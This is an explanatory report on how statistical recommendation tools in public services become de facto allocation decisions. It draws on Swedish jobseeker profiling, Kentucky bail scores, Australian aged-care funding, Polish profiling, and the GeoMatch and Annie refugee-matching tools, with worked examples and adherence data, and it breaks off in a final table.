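# When algorithmic recommendations become de facto allocation decisions in public services

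## What separates a recommendation from an allocation decision?

Public services regularly have fewer training places, flats or care funds than people ask for, and many agencies now use statistical tools to suggest who should get them. Employment services in the United States began using such tools in the 1990s, and those in roughly a third of OECD countries have adopted them, according to *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025). Agencies usually say that the tool only advises and that an official, such as a caseworker, judge, police officer or placement officer, decides. Sometimes this is accurate, but in other cases the advice determines the outcome even though no law makes it binding.

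Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, shows how hard it can be to tell a recommendation from an allocation decision. Suppose a jobseeker who has been out of work for 200 days has a remote meeting with a caseworker in October 2022. The agency's tool has turned 26 pieces of information about her, including her age, education and local unemployment rate, into a score. The caseworker sees only one of three results, not the score itself. Independent Search means she looks for work mostly on her own, with digital self-service tools; Job Search Assistance means coaching from a private provider; and Intensive Support means something like vocational training or a language course. Her result is Independent Search. According to the agency's notice to jobseekers, *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, the tool "proposes" a level of support and the employment officer then decides.

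Under the working rules Rambjer describes, the caseworker could move this jobseeker to Intensive Support based on the interview alone, but needed a committee's approval to move her to Job Search Assistance. The recommendation was therefore much easier to override in one direction than in the other.

### One prediction, many recommendations

Allocation here means deciding who receives a limited service, place or benefit, or who bears a burden such as an inspection. The recipient is the person whose service or burden is at stake. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen to that person, such as their chance of finding work within six months. A recommendation is a suggested action, and turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a rule that somebody chose. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail judges in Kentucky, calls this rule a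 "normative mapping from predictions to actions". The rule is usually a cutoff, the score at which the recommended action changes.

In Kentucky, the same risk scores could have led to very different recommendations depending on the cutoff. A checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. In June 2011, a state law began to recommend release without money bail (a payment required for release) for everyone who scored below 14. About 90 per cent of cases fell below that cutoff, but judges had previously granted such release in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched existing practice; a cutoff of 2 would have recommended release less often than judges had been granting it.

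The Swedish agency changed its cutoffs on 8 September 2022. Until then, a jobseeker who had been unemployed for 200 days needed a score above 0.2 to be recommended for Independent Search. From that date, the required score rose with every stretch of unemployment beyond 180 days. Someone at 200 days with a score just over 0.2 could therefore get Independent Search on 7 September, while someone with an identical record and the same job prospects got a programme the next day.

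An accurate prediction does not by itself make a good recommendation. The Swedish tool estimates who is unlikely to find work unaided, but other jobseekers may gain more from a course, and Rambjer points out that the agency cares about both groups. Recommending programmes to those least likely to find work unaided is a decision about priorities, and officials can disagree with it even if they accept all of the tool's estimates.

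### From advice to rule

Albright arranges decision systems in four settings, from least to most reliant on an algorithm:

1. Officials receive no information from an algorithm.
2. Officials receive predictions and work out for themselves what to do with them.
3. Officials receive predictions together with recommendations.
4. Rules built on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

Kentucky moved from predictions alone to predictions with recommendations in June 2011. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains the same arrangement with a more everyday example from lending. An algorithm estimates how likely an applicant is to default, the firm recommends refusing applicants who fall below some threshold, and an employee makes the final decision.

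In Support at Home, Australia's home-care programme for older people, rules dictate the outcome. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm turns them into one of eight funding levels. Internal emails and talking points in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show how staff learned what they could still change. The assessment manual for 1 November 2025 let assessors override the recommendation only for short-term care and residential care. It told them not to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

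The same documents contain an earlier review of the trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The consultancy mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification that would run alongside funding assessments for a while. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

Australia's new Aged Care Act took effect on the same day as the manual and requires officials to set levels by the methods its rules prescribe, so Australia is not a clear case of practice drifting away from law. But a tool's recommendations can also become nearly binding without a change in the statute. One reason is that officials may have something to lose by departing from them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who treats the recommendation as a default. A judge,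 for example, may hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment regardless of what the judge privately believes about the defendant. In the model, this makes officials respond to recommendations more than they should. Albright interprets the Kentucky results similarly, because judges there changed their decisions when recommendations were introduced, although most already had the predictions.

Departing from a recommendation can also be harder at some times than at others. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face competitive partisan elections, finds that just before the vote they become much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and that release decisions return to normal shortly afterwards. The judges' legal powers do not explain this swing. In Sweden, an administrative requirement, the committee, made departing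 harder.

Software can also keep applying a rule after the law has dropped it. In 2022 a change in Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a jobseeker's payments. The computer system was not updated, and for more than two years it went on stopping payments without officials exercising that discretion, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, *Automation in the TCF*, examined why a reform that the employment department had itself developed never reached its policies and processes. Someone who read only the statute would have wrongly concluded that officials were using their new discretion before payments stopped.

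### A test in two parts

Since the law can mislead in both directions, the test has to look at what happens in practice. Two questions do most of the work:

1. Would a different recommendation have produced a different outcome in the same case?
2. Could someone with the authority, the information and the time have reached another outcome at a reasonable cost?

A formally optional recommendation is a de facto allocation when it influences the decision and nobody can readily reach a different one, because it then settles the outcome.

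If both answers are yes, the recommendation influenced the decision but did not settle it. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court employee on the phone. If both answers are no, the outcome was determined by something else, perhaps the budget having already run out.

It is hard to tell whether a recommendation influenced the decision in one person's case, because nobody can observe the same case with a different recommendation. Researchers have to compare groups instead. Albright, for instance, compares defendants just under the Kentucky cutoff with those just over it, before and after the law. For an individual, researchers can often give only a probability that the recommendation influenced the decision.

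Answering the question about alternatives requires looking at a caseworker's authority and other working conditions. The Swedish caseworker had the authority to choose Intensive Support, but did not see the score and so could not tell whether the jobseeker had cleared the cutoff narrowly or by a wide margin. The caseworker also had real power to correct the jobseeker's details and run the tool again, but the result still depended on the tool's own rule. The jobseeker could ask for another meeting at any time and would probably meet a different caseworker. Whether this route has a "reasonable cost" is a matter of judgement, and getting a place months later is a different outcome from getting one today.

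### Three routes to a de facto allocation

A recommendation most simply becomes an allocation decision when officials follow the tool. They may trust it, fear blame for departing from it, or lack the time to build a case against it. The recipient then deals with an official who could decide otherwise but in practice does not.

A recommendation can also become an allocation decision because the recipient may have no usable alternative, even when the official is open to argument. Swedish caseworkers must let jobseekers explain any disagreement with a proposed programme. If the caseworker still thinks the programme is right and the jobseeker still refuses, a monitoring unit decides whether to impose a sanction. Jobseekers can therefore refuse, but someone without a wage may be unable to risk a sanction. In Australia, older people can ask for a review of their assessment, and some 800 have done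 so since the new system began. But they often do not know the reasoning behind the score they would have to contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

Finally, a recommendation can become an allocation decision when a ranking is used to distribute a fixed supply, even without a compliant official or a trapped recipient. Albright contrasts bail with the American system for housing homeless people, which ranks them by vulnerability or need and allocates the available housing in that order. Suppose 40 flats come free and 200 people are on the list. The person in 41st place gets nothing, whatever any official thinks of her case. An official may be able to move her up, but only by pushing somebody else below the cutoff, whereas a judge can release one more defendant without taking anything from the next.

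Australia's home-care system also has such a queue. A second algorithm sets each person's priority, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), which reports one family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Because of such waits, two people approved for the same level of funding can receive very different amounts of care in the same year, though a single complaint cannot establish how often the order is wrong.

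### Three hard cases

The adherence rate, the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation, is a poor measure of influence because officials may have made the same decisions without the tool. Kentucky's judges, for example, were already releasing about a third of defendants without money bail before anyone recommended it, and a later recommendation changed nothing when it matched what a judge would have done anyway. A better measure is the influence rate, which is the share of cases in which officials follow the recommendation after seeing it, counting only those in which they would otherwise have decided differently.

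Agreement can also make a binding rule hard to notice. An Australian assessor may think level 4 is right for an applicant, but if the algorithm had produced level 3, the applicant would have received level 3. The test uses a different recommendation because checking only whether the official agreed with the actual one would miss the rule.

A mandatory tool allocates little if officials ignore its recommendations. In 2012 the Swedish employment service introduced an earlier profiling tool that caseworkers were always to use when registering jobseekers, according to *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a Swedish report that drew on a survey, found that many caseworkers were critical of the tool and saw limited use in it. They complained of too little time and unclear instructions. Local managers believed that caseworkers gave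 the results more weight than the caseworkers reported. If the caseworkers described their own habits accurately, a different recommendation would often not have changed the outcome, and the tool allocated little. But they may have underestimated its influence, and those with less experience used it more.

The American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools used by courts in Kentucky and Virginia recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants but had little effect on judges' incarceration decisions. Albright's findings from one of the same states seem to conflict with this, but they concern the first bail decision, and a change there does not necessarily change the number of people in jail.

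A shortlist that leaves options out is the most awkward of the three cases. In Sweden, Job Search Assistance could not be recommended until a jobseeker had been out of work for 250 days, reduced to 180 in September 2022. A caseworker who met someone on day 100 could accept Independent Search or reject it in favour of Intensive Support. A log of such decisions might show many overrides even though none of these jobseekers could get Job Search Assistance. The test therefore has to cover which options are available as well as which one is recommended. Here an eligibility rule excluded the option, so a jobseeker who objects has a dispute with whoever wrote the rule. Where an option is missing only because of how someone built the list, and officials have no practical way to add it back, the list is a de facto allocation.

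### Why a binding recommendation can be defensible

A binding recommendation is not necessarily bad, because discretion can also make outcomes depend on chance. Swedish jobseekers pick a time slot for their meeting, and the agency assigns caseworkers to the slots more or less at random. If caseworkers differ in how readily they depart from the tool, the support a person gets depends partly on the slot she chose. The American Constitution Society reports "tremendous variation" between judges in how closely they follow risk recommendations, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that judges follow them inconsistently for different types of defendants. Overriding the tool does not reliably improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when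 they overrode it.

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also cited consistency, saying it limited overrides to achieve "consistent and equitable outcomes for clients". That aim is reasonable, but a consistent rule repeats its mistakes for everyone in the same position. A funding level one step too low can cost an older person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent, Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. His investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, Socialmag notes, so it does not show whether assessors working alone would have made fewer errors. He nonetheless recommended changing the law to let assessors override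 the algorithm when it makes a mistake. A Senate committee has called for the same change, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, and the government has promised an independent review of the assessments for the first half of 2027.

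## How do the tools turn data into a recommended allocation?

Public services use both profiling tools and matching tools to recommend allocations. A profiling tool scores each person separately and sorts people into categories of service. The Swedish employment service uses one for jobseekers. A matching tool assigns many people to limited places at once, so one person's placement affects where others can go. Refugee agencies use matching tools to suggest where in a country each family should live. Both kinds of tool base their predictions on records of earlier jobseekers or refugees.

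### From a jobseeker's record to a category

Sweden's employment service designed its 2022 tool to predict, from 26 inputs, whether a jobseeker would find work on her own within six months. When she registered online, she entered details such as her age, country of birth, education, any disability, the job she wanted and her experience in it. The agency's software added her history from its registers, including earlier spells of unemployment and programmes she had attended, and facts about her postcode area, such as the unemployment rate, the median income and the share of residents with foreign citizenship.

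Rambjer reports that the agency could only use inputs from a single database and had no way to verify what jobseekers said about themselves. With so little information about individuals, the tool relied heavily on facts about their postcode areas and had trouble distinguishing between neighbours.

The tool used these inputs to estimate the probability of full-time work within six months and the probability of part-time work, then added them to get a score between 0 and 1. A jobseeker with a 15 per cent chance of full-time work and a 10 per cent chance of part-time work would score 0.25. Someone with chances of 5 and 20 per cent would get the same score, although her prospects of a full-time job are much worse. The score was meant to rank jobseekers, and Rambjer warns against reading it as a probability.

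The software then compared the score with the cutoff, which from 8 September 2022 rose after 180 days out of work. From then on, the main rules were as follows:

| Score | First 180 days out of work | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Intensive Support | Intensive Support |
| Above 0.2 but below the rising cutoff | Independent Search | Job Search Assistance |
| Above the rising cutoff | Independent Search | Independent Search |

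A jobseeker could therefore move from Independent Search to Job Search Assistance because time had passed, even if her score stayed the same. The 2022 tool took account of the current spell of unemployment only in this way.

With these cutoffs, the tool recommended Independent Search in about 96 per cent of cases in Rambjer's sample before the September change and 84 per cent afterwards. Recommendations of Job Search Assistance rose from 20 to almost 5,000. The new cutoffs do not explain all of that rise, because the sample covers people who became unemployed in 2022, and few of them had reached 180 days by early September.

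For jobseekers close to the boundaries between categories, the agency sometimes picked the recommended category at random so that researchers could evaluate Job Search Assistance. Caseworkers could not have spotted these cases from the score, because the screen showed only the category.

The software usually ran when jobseekers registered, so most had a recommendation before they spoke to anyone. When caseworkers ran it again at the first meeting, the recommendation changed in 5 per cent of cases.

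The agency reported that the tool classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. For every 100 jobseekers, it classified about 11 more correctly than random classification would have. The 68 per cent figure does not show which mistakes the tool made, and different mistakes have different consequences. If the tool overestimates someone's chances of finding work, that person may not get a course they need. If it underestimates them, the agency may pay for a course for someone who was about to find work anyway.

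The outcome records were also unreliable. When the agency checked files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent contained notes about a job or full-time studies that nobody had entered in the register. The agency had trained the tool on that register, so the training data counted some people who had found work or begun studying as if they had not. The agency's help also makes the tool's accuracy harder to measure. If the tool predicts that a jobseeker will not find work alone, and she finds work after a course, the prediction counts as wrong even though it may have been right. Because the agency assumes that its programmes help, it regards its accuracy figures as conservative.

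The agency replaced the tool in April 2023 because it performed poorly. It trained the new version on everyone registered as unemployed, rather than only new registrants as before, and added time out of work as an input. Caseworkers now also get a ranked list of the features that most influenced the prediction. The agency puts the new version's accuracy at 74.9 per cent, against the same 57 per cent baseline.

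### Predicting a family's chances in each place

A profiling tool can work with one score per person, but a matching tool needs a separate prediction for each place the person might live, because the best place for one refugee may be a poor one for another. A French speaker, for instance, may gain more from moving to Geneva than to Zurich.

The two best-documented matching tools for refugees are GeoMatch and Annie. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch. HIAS, an American resettlement agency, began using Annie in 2017, according to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* by Ahani, Gölz and colleagues.

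Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration used an early version of GeoMatch to recommend one of the country's 26 cantons for each family or single refugee. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate statistical model for each canton predicted the share of the next three years that an adult would spend in work. The models used gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. They did not use education, occupation, work experience or knowledge of the local language, because the Swiss register did not contain this information.

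Since a family moves together, the tool has to combine the predictions for its members. The Swiss authority asked for the average across the adults. Annie uses the expected number of family members who will find work. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch version of GeoMatch uses the chance that at least one member will find work.

These choices can change which place ranks first. For example, a couple could live in either of two towns. In the first, one partner has a 60 per cent chance of finding a job and the other has a 20 per cent chance. In the second, each has a 40 per cent chance. Both towns have the same average chance, 40 per cent, and the same expected number of workers, 0.8. But if the partners' chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds work is 68 per cent in the first town and 64 per cent in the second. The Dutch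 method would therefore favour the first town, where one partner has poor prospects. Alajak and colleagues worry that such a method can hide disadvantages for women.

The three tools also define success differently. Annie predicts employment within 90 days of arrival, the measure the American government uses to assess resettlement agencies. The Swiss version counts months in work over three years. The Dutch version counts any job in the first 12 months after a refugee moves into housing, so a single day's work is enough. A region with many short seasonal jobs could do well on the Dutch measure and badly on the Swiss one.

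The Dutch reception agency, COA, has said that GeoMatch matches refugees' skills and preferences with the needs of regional labour markets. Alajak and colleagues, who examined 35 documents from freedom of information requests, dispute this. The tool's databases record how earlier refugees fared in each region, but not what employers there currently need. In the developers' own charts, age and the date of assignment influenced the predictions much more than experience in farming or IT did, even in regions known for those industries.

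The charts show how much an input moved the predictions but not in which direction, and charts of this kind tend to favour inputs with many possible values, such as age, over yes-or-no inputs, such as experience in farming. Even so, COA's description seems to overstate how much information the tool has about skills. The developers also left out refugees who had moved on to a second region, because it was unclear which region to credit for a later job. About 20 per cent of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, so the exclusion may remove many of the placements that worked out badly.

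### Three families and three towns

Once a matching tool has its predictions, it looks for the combination of placements with the highest total. A small example shows what this involves. Three families need a home, three towns have room for one family each, and the tool has predicted each family's chance of employment in each town:

| | Town X | Town Y | Town Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
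| Family B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Family C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

All three families would do best in X, but only one can live there. Of the six possible arrangements, the best puts A in Y, B in X and C in Z. If the predictions are right, an average of 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.30 = 1.35 of the three families would find work. No other arrangement gives more than 1.20.

Family A has the highest chance in X, but the tool recommends X to family B because B would lose the most by going elsewhere. B's chance drops by 0.25 in its next-best town, compared with 0.10 for A and 0.05 for C.

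A matching tool may therefore recommend a place that isn't the recipient's best option. Family A goes to the town where it has its second-best chance of finding work, and family C goes to the town where its chance is lowest. An official who told family A that it was most likely to find work in Y would be wrong, even though the tool had worked as intended. How much families lose varies. Bansak and colleagues found that GeoMatch mostly led to placements in Swiss cantons near the top of each refugee's own ranking.

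As with the ranked housing list in the United States, an override here displaces someone else. Suppose an official moves A to X. B now has to go to Y or Z, and the best achievable total falls to 1.20. If C stays in Z, A gains 0.10 and B loses 0.25.

The override may still be right. The official may know that A has a job offer in X, which the tool's data would not include. If A's true chance in X is above 0.75, moving A there raises the total. Or A may have a grandmother in X who needs care, which an employment score does not count. But the official sees A's reasons and can easily overlook B's loss.

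Real tools solve the same kind of problem with many more families and rules. HIAS works with local organisations, called affiliates, that receive refugees. Each affiliate has an annual limit on the number of people it can take, so a family of five uses five places. Annie also rules out affiliates that lack something a family needs, such as an interpreter or support for single parents. Refugees with relatives in the United States go to live near them, so Annie makes recommendations only for the others.

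In Switzerland, each canton receives a share of asylum cases roughly in proportion to its population, and the authority applies the same proportions separately to several nationality groups. GeoMatch can recommend only placements that fit both rules. Like the choice of outcome, these rules are policy decisions. They can keep a family out of its best canton even if no other family would have gained more from the place.

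### Keeping places for families who have not arrived

In the example, all three families arrived together. In practice, refugees arrive over many months, and officials must place each family before they know who will come next. A simple approach, called a greedy method, is to give each family the best place still free. If the families arrived in the order A, B, C, this method would put A in X, B in Y and C in Z. The total would be 1.20, no better than after the override.

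Annie originally used a greedy method for each weekly group of arrivals. Ahani and colleagues found that many families had their highest predicted employment at the same affiliate, though some would gain much more there than others. The greedy method filled that affiliate early in the year, partly with families who gained little from it, so there was often no room when a family with a lot to gain arrived.

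The revised version of Annie also takes account of what later arrivals lose when a family uses up a place. For each possible place, it does the following calculation:

*value of the place = family's predicted employment there − expected loss for later arrivals*

In the example, suppose A arrives first and the tool predicts that B and C will follow. With every town open, the best total for B and C is 0.90. If A takes X, that total falls by 0.30 to 0.60, so X is worth A's own 0.60 minus 0.30, or 0.30. If A takes Y, the total falls by only 0.05 to 0.85, so Y is worth 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Z is worth A's full 0.30 because taking it doesn't lower the total for B and C. The tool recommends Y, and B can still go to X.

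In practice, nobody knows in advance who B and C will be, so Annie uses samples of recent arrivals to estimate the loss. The estimate also depends on how many refugees will come, and the government sometimes revises that number during the year.

Ahani and colleagues tested the method on HIAS records from 2014 to 2019. It achieved over 98 per cent of the employment that a planner who knew every arrival in advance could have achieved, compared with about 90 per cent for the greedy method. The new method therefore makes better use of the predicted employment scores, but the test treated those scores as true, so it cannot show how many more refugees would actually have found work.

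The Swiss and Dutch versions of GeoMatch handle the same problem slightly differently. The Swiss version simulated the expected arrivals and recommended the canton where a placement would least disrupt the places they were likely to need. The Dutch version gives each region a score that combines a family's chance of finding a job there, the effect on future refugees and whether the region is already too full or too empty.

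Alajak and colleagues criticise this approach for putting the overall result ahead of individual opportunities. Their description is accurate, and the three-family example shows why this happens. But any method of allocating scarce places must disappoint someone. A first-come rule, for example, favours whoever arrives early. Their stronger objection is that neither the refugee nor the employee who interviews her can see why the tool favoured one region over another.

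An override can also affect people who have not yet arrived. If an official gives one family a place that the tool was holding for a later one, the later family may lose that place before it has even applied. It cannot object, and nobody may ever connect its eventual placement with the earlier override.

### Where officials use GeoMatch

In the Netherlands, COA began a GeoMatch pilot in 2021, and Alajak and colleagues describe the tool as being in a "trial phase" since 2025. It covers 35 labour market regions. After interviewing a refugee, a COA employee receives three suggested regions and can add up to three more. A separate decision-maker then picks one from the combined list. Swiss officers saw a single recommended canton, which they could accept or override. The Dutch arrangement makes it easier to propose another region, but the person who met the refugee does not make the final choice.

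Switzerland was the first country to try GeoMatch, starting in January 2020. Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions* describes pilots with the Swiss and Dutch governments as under way. In Canada, which has also piloted the tool, the developers intended it to advise newcomers choosing where to live.

In the United States, the resettlement agency Global Refuge, then called Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, launched GeoMatch in April 2023 for refugees without ties in the country, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Harnessing AI For Refugee Placement*. Staff used it to generate recommendations for more than 1,600 refugees, Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* reports. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* explains that this first version helped staff find suitable sites faster and spread arrivals evenly between them, and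 that the lab planned to add employment recommendations later. Because the first version did not aim to raise employment, the time it saved is not evidence that it improved refugees' job prospects.

American agencies probably have few new arrivals to place now. In March 2026 a federal appeals court left in place the Trump administration's ban on processing and admitting refugees, according to RCUSA (2026), a refugee coalition. The ban affects Annie as well as GeoMatch.

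### Projected and measured gains

For years, all published estimates of GeoMatch's benefits came from backtests. In a backtest, researchers take refugees whom officials have already placed, have the tool reassign them, and use a statistical model to predict how they would have fared in the new places. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) reported that the tool's placements would have raised employment among a group of asylum seekers in Switzerland from 15 to 26 per cent. In the American backtest, the median refugee's predicted chance of finding a job more than doubled.

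Backtests are useful for deciding whether a tool is worth trying, but they don't involve relocating anyone. They cannot fully capture how officials respond to the recommendations, or what happens if the labour market changes after developers train the tool.

In the Swiss randomised trial, a computer assigned about 2,000 cases, each a family or a single refugee, to one of two groups between January 2020 and June 2023. For one group, officers saw the canton GeoMatch recommended. For the other, they saw a canton the system had drawn at random from those the quotas allowed, a method similar to the usual Swiss procedure. Neither officers nor refugees knew which group a case was in. Officers followed the recommendation they saw in 97 per cent of cases.

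Each group had its own places, and each canton received the same number of people from each group, so GeoMatch could not improve its results by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Any gain had to come from a better fit between refugees and cantons.

Bansak and colleagues found that adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3 per cent of months over three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.8 more months in work over the three years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true average effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

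The increase was 3.9 points for refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, but the researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 or 2021. They think the pandemic probably explains the difference, because the tool had learned from earlier labour markets. Among the cantons it ranked highly for a refugee, the ranking barely predicted success during the pandemic but became informative afterwards. This explanation is plausible, although the researchers had not specified the comparison between years in advance. It also points to a weakness of long-term targets. The authority retrained the models roughly every quarter, but it had to wait three years to observe each three-year outcome.

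In the trial, GeoMatch also raised the share of cases in which an adult held a job for at least six months by 5.6 percentage points. It had no clear effect on whether anyone in the family worked at all during the three years. The Dutch definition of success requires only a single day's work, so by that measure an increase in lasting employment could be hard to detect.

GeoMatch's measured gain is much smaller than the projected one. Three years after placement, 44.8 per cent of adults in the comparison group had a job, and GeoMatch raised this by 4.6 percentage points, or about a tenth. The Swiss backtest had projected an increase of nearly three-quarters. The two figures cover different groups of people, and the trial gave the tool few inputs, strict nationality quotas and only half of the available places. A less restricted version might do better, as Bansak and colleagues expect, but no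 trial has yet shown this. Until one does, an agency deciding whether to adopt GeoMatch should give the trial much more weight than the backtests.

Even the smaller gain may be worth having, because the tool is cheap to run. The researchers assume a running cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult and estimate a net benefit to the government of about 1,300 francs, excluding the cost of developing the tool. Many of the researchers belong to the lab that built it, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But they registered their analysis plan before they received the employment data, which came from government registers.

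The trial compared GeoMatch with random placement under quotas, not with placement by an official who had interviewed the family and chosen a canton with its prospects in mind. This matters in the Netherlands, where COA staff already considered job opportunities, relatives and medical needs before GeoMatch was introduced. COA hopes the tool will raise first-year employment by four percentage points, or a third. The Swiss result shows that such matching can help, but Dutch refugees may gain less if staff were already making some of the same matches.

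## How often are recommendations followed, and what does that show?

Officers in the Swiss refugee trial accepted 97 per cent of the cantons they saw on screen. Figures like this are often used as evidence that a tool binds officials. Acceptance was similarly high in Polish job centres, which used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that caseworkers corrected fewer than 4 per cent of the tool's results, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics put the share at just under 1 in 100. Adherence seems to be lower in courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), which reviews research on risk tools for judges, describes a bail trial with a rate of about 70 per cent.

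| Service | Years | What counted as an override | Adherence rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker profiling, Poland | 2014–2019 | Caseworker changed the recommended category | Above 96% | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur |
| Jobseeker profiling, Poland | Early years of the tool | Caseworker changed the recommended category | Just over 99% | AlgorithmWatch |
| Refugee placement, Switzerland | 2020–2023 | Officer chose a canton other than the one shown | 97% | Bansak and colleagues |
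| Jobseeker support, Sweden | 2022 | Jobseeker got a programme against a recommendation of Independent Search, or the reverse | 86.5% on average | Rambjer |
| Bail, United States | Results published from 2023 | Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | About 70% | Dyevre and Shahvaroughi |

Another Swiss experiment probably belongs at the bottom of this table, but there is no percentage to enter. Behncke and colleagues (2006) gave a randomly selected group of caseworkers a tool for choosing jobseekers' programmes. Compliance was poor, which Rambjer gives as the reason the study found no significant differences in employment between the groups. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether the recommendations were good.

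The rates in the table are hard to compare. A Swiss officer who rejected the recommendation could pick any of 25 other cantons, while a Polish caseworker had two other categories to choose from. The figures also come from different kinds of records, and the Polish records left out one of the main ways caseworkers got around the tool.

### Poland's missing overrides

The Polish tool sorted jobseekers into three profiles using 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them, including age, gender and education, from the register. The caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. The software then scored each answer from 0 to 8 points, weighted and added the scores, and compared the total with cutoffs.

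Jobseekers in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile I could use job placement and, if the caseworker could justify it, some other services. Profile III gave access to special programmes that hardly existed in practice. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that about 2 per cent of jobseekers were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

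Caseworkers had the final say, but they accepted almost all of the tool's results. They had to justify a decision only if it departed from the recommendation. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Neither reason suggests much confidence in the tool. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent thought the system should change.

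Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that caseworkers also sometimes used the answers they entered to influence the result. One interview question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work, and the caseworker had to match the jobseeker's reply to one of 22 options, which left room for discretion. If a caseworker picked the option that led to profile II and then accepted profile II, the records would show agreement even though the caseworker had chosen the outcome.

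Niklas found that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker expected. Any of these habits could leave very few corrections in the records, so the correction rate cannot show how common each one was.

There is better evidence that the Polish tool determined many outcomes. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of jobseekers in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, then changed these targets to 70 and 15 per cent without announcing it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained ministry documents with an estimate that this would affect the categories of more than 10 per cent of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. Caseworkers corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, so if the estimate was right, they cannot have overridden most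 of the changes, though they may have reversed some through the answers they entered.

Jobseekers also had few ways to reverse their profiles. Niklas reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling deprived jobseekers of a right of appeal. A different formula would have given many people a different profile, which they could not easily have changed. This is a stronger reason than the adherence rate to call the Polish profiles de facto allocations.

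### Sweden's easy agreements

The Swedish figure has the opposite problem, because it probably includes some overrides that never happened. The agency's data did not record caseworkers' assignment decisions directly, so Rambjer inferred them mainly from what jobseekers did next. If a jobseeker started a programme within three months, Rambjer counted the decision as assignment to a programme; if not, she usually counted it as Independent Search. If a caseworker followed a recommendation of Intensive Support and chose a course, but the jobseeker found work before the course began, this method would record an override.

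The agency's log would have missed most departures. Caseworkers had to record a reason only when they departed from a recommendation of Job Search Assistance, and they recorded one 3,161 times. Applying Rambjer's average deviation rate of 13.5 per cent to the 130,705 decisions she studied gives about 17,600 departures.

The overall rate also hides a large difference between the two kinds of recommendation. The tool recommended Independent Search for 91 per cent of jobseekers. If caseworkers had ignored the tool and sent everyone to Independent Search, the adherence rate would therefore have been 91 per cent, higher than the actual rate of 86.5 per cent.

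Caseworkers sent 87.4 per cent to Independent Search. For the totals to fit, they must have moved about 8.5 per cent of all jobseekers from Independent Search into a programme and about 5 per cent the other way. The tool had recommended a programme for only 9 per cent, so caseworkers departed from roughly half of those recommendations. This is a rough calculation, since the 13.5 per cent departure rate is an average across caseworkers and includes jobseekers who found work before a course began. Still, the high overall rate of agreement comes mostly from jobseekers whom both the tool and the caseworkers assigned to Independent Search.

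### Two offices, one influence rate

The influence rate also depends on what officials would have done without the tool, which no record of overrides shows. Consider two offices with 1,000 cases each:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which officials would match the tool unaided | 900 | 500 |
| Cases in which they match it after seeing the recommendation | 960 | 800 |
| **Adherence rate** | **96%** | **80%** |
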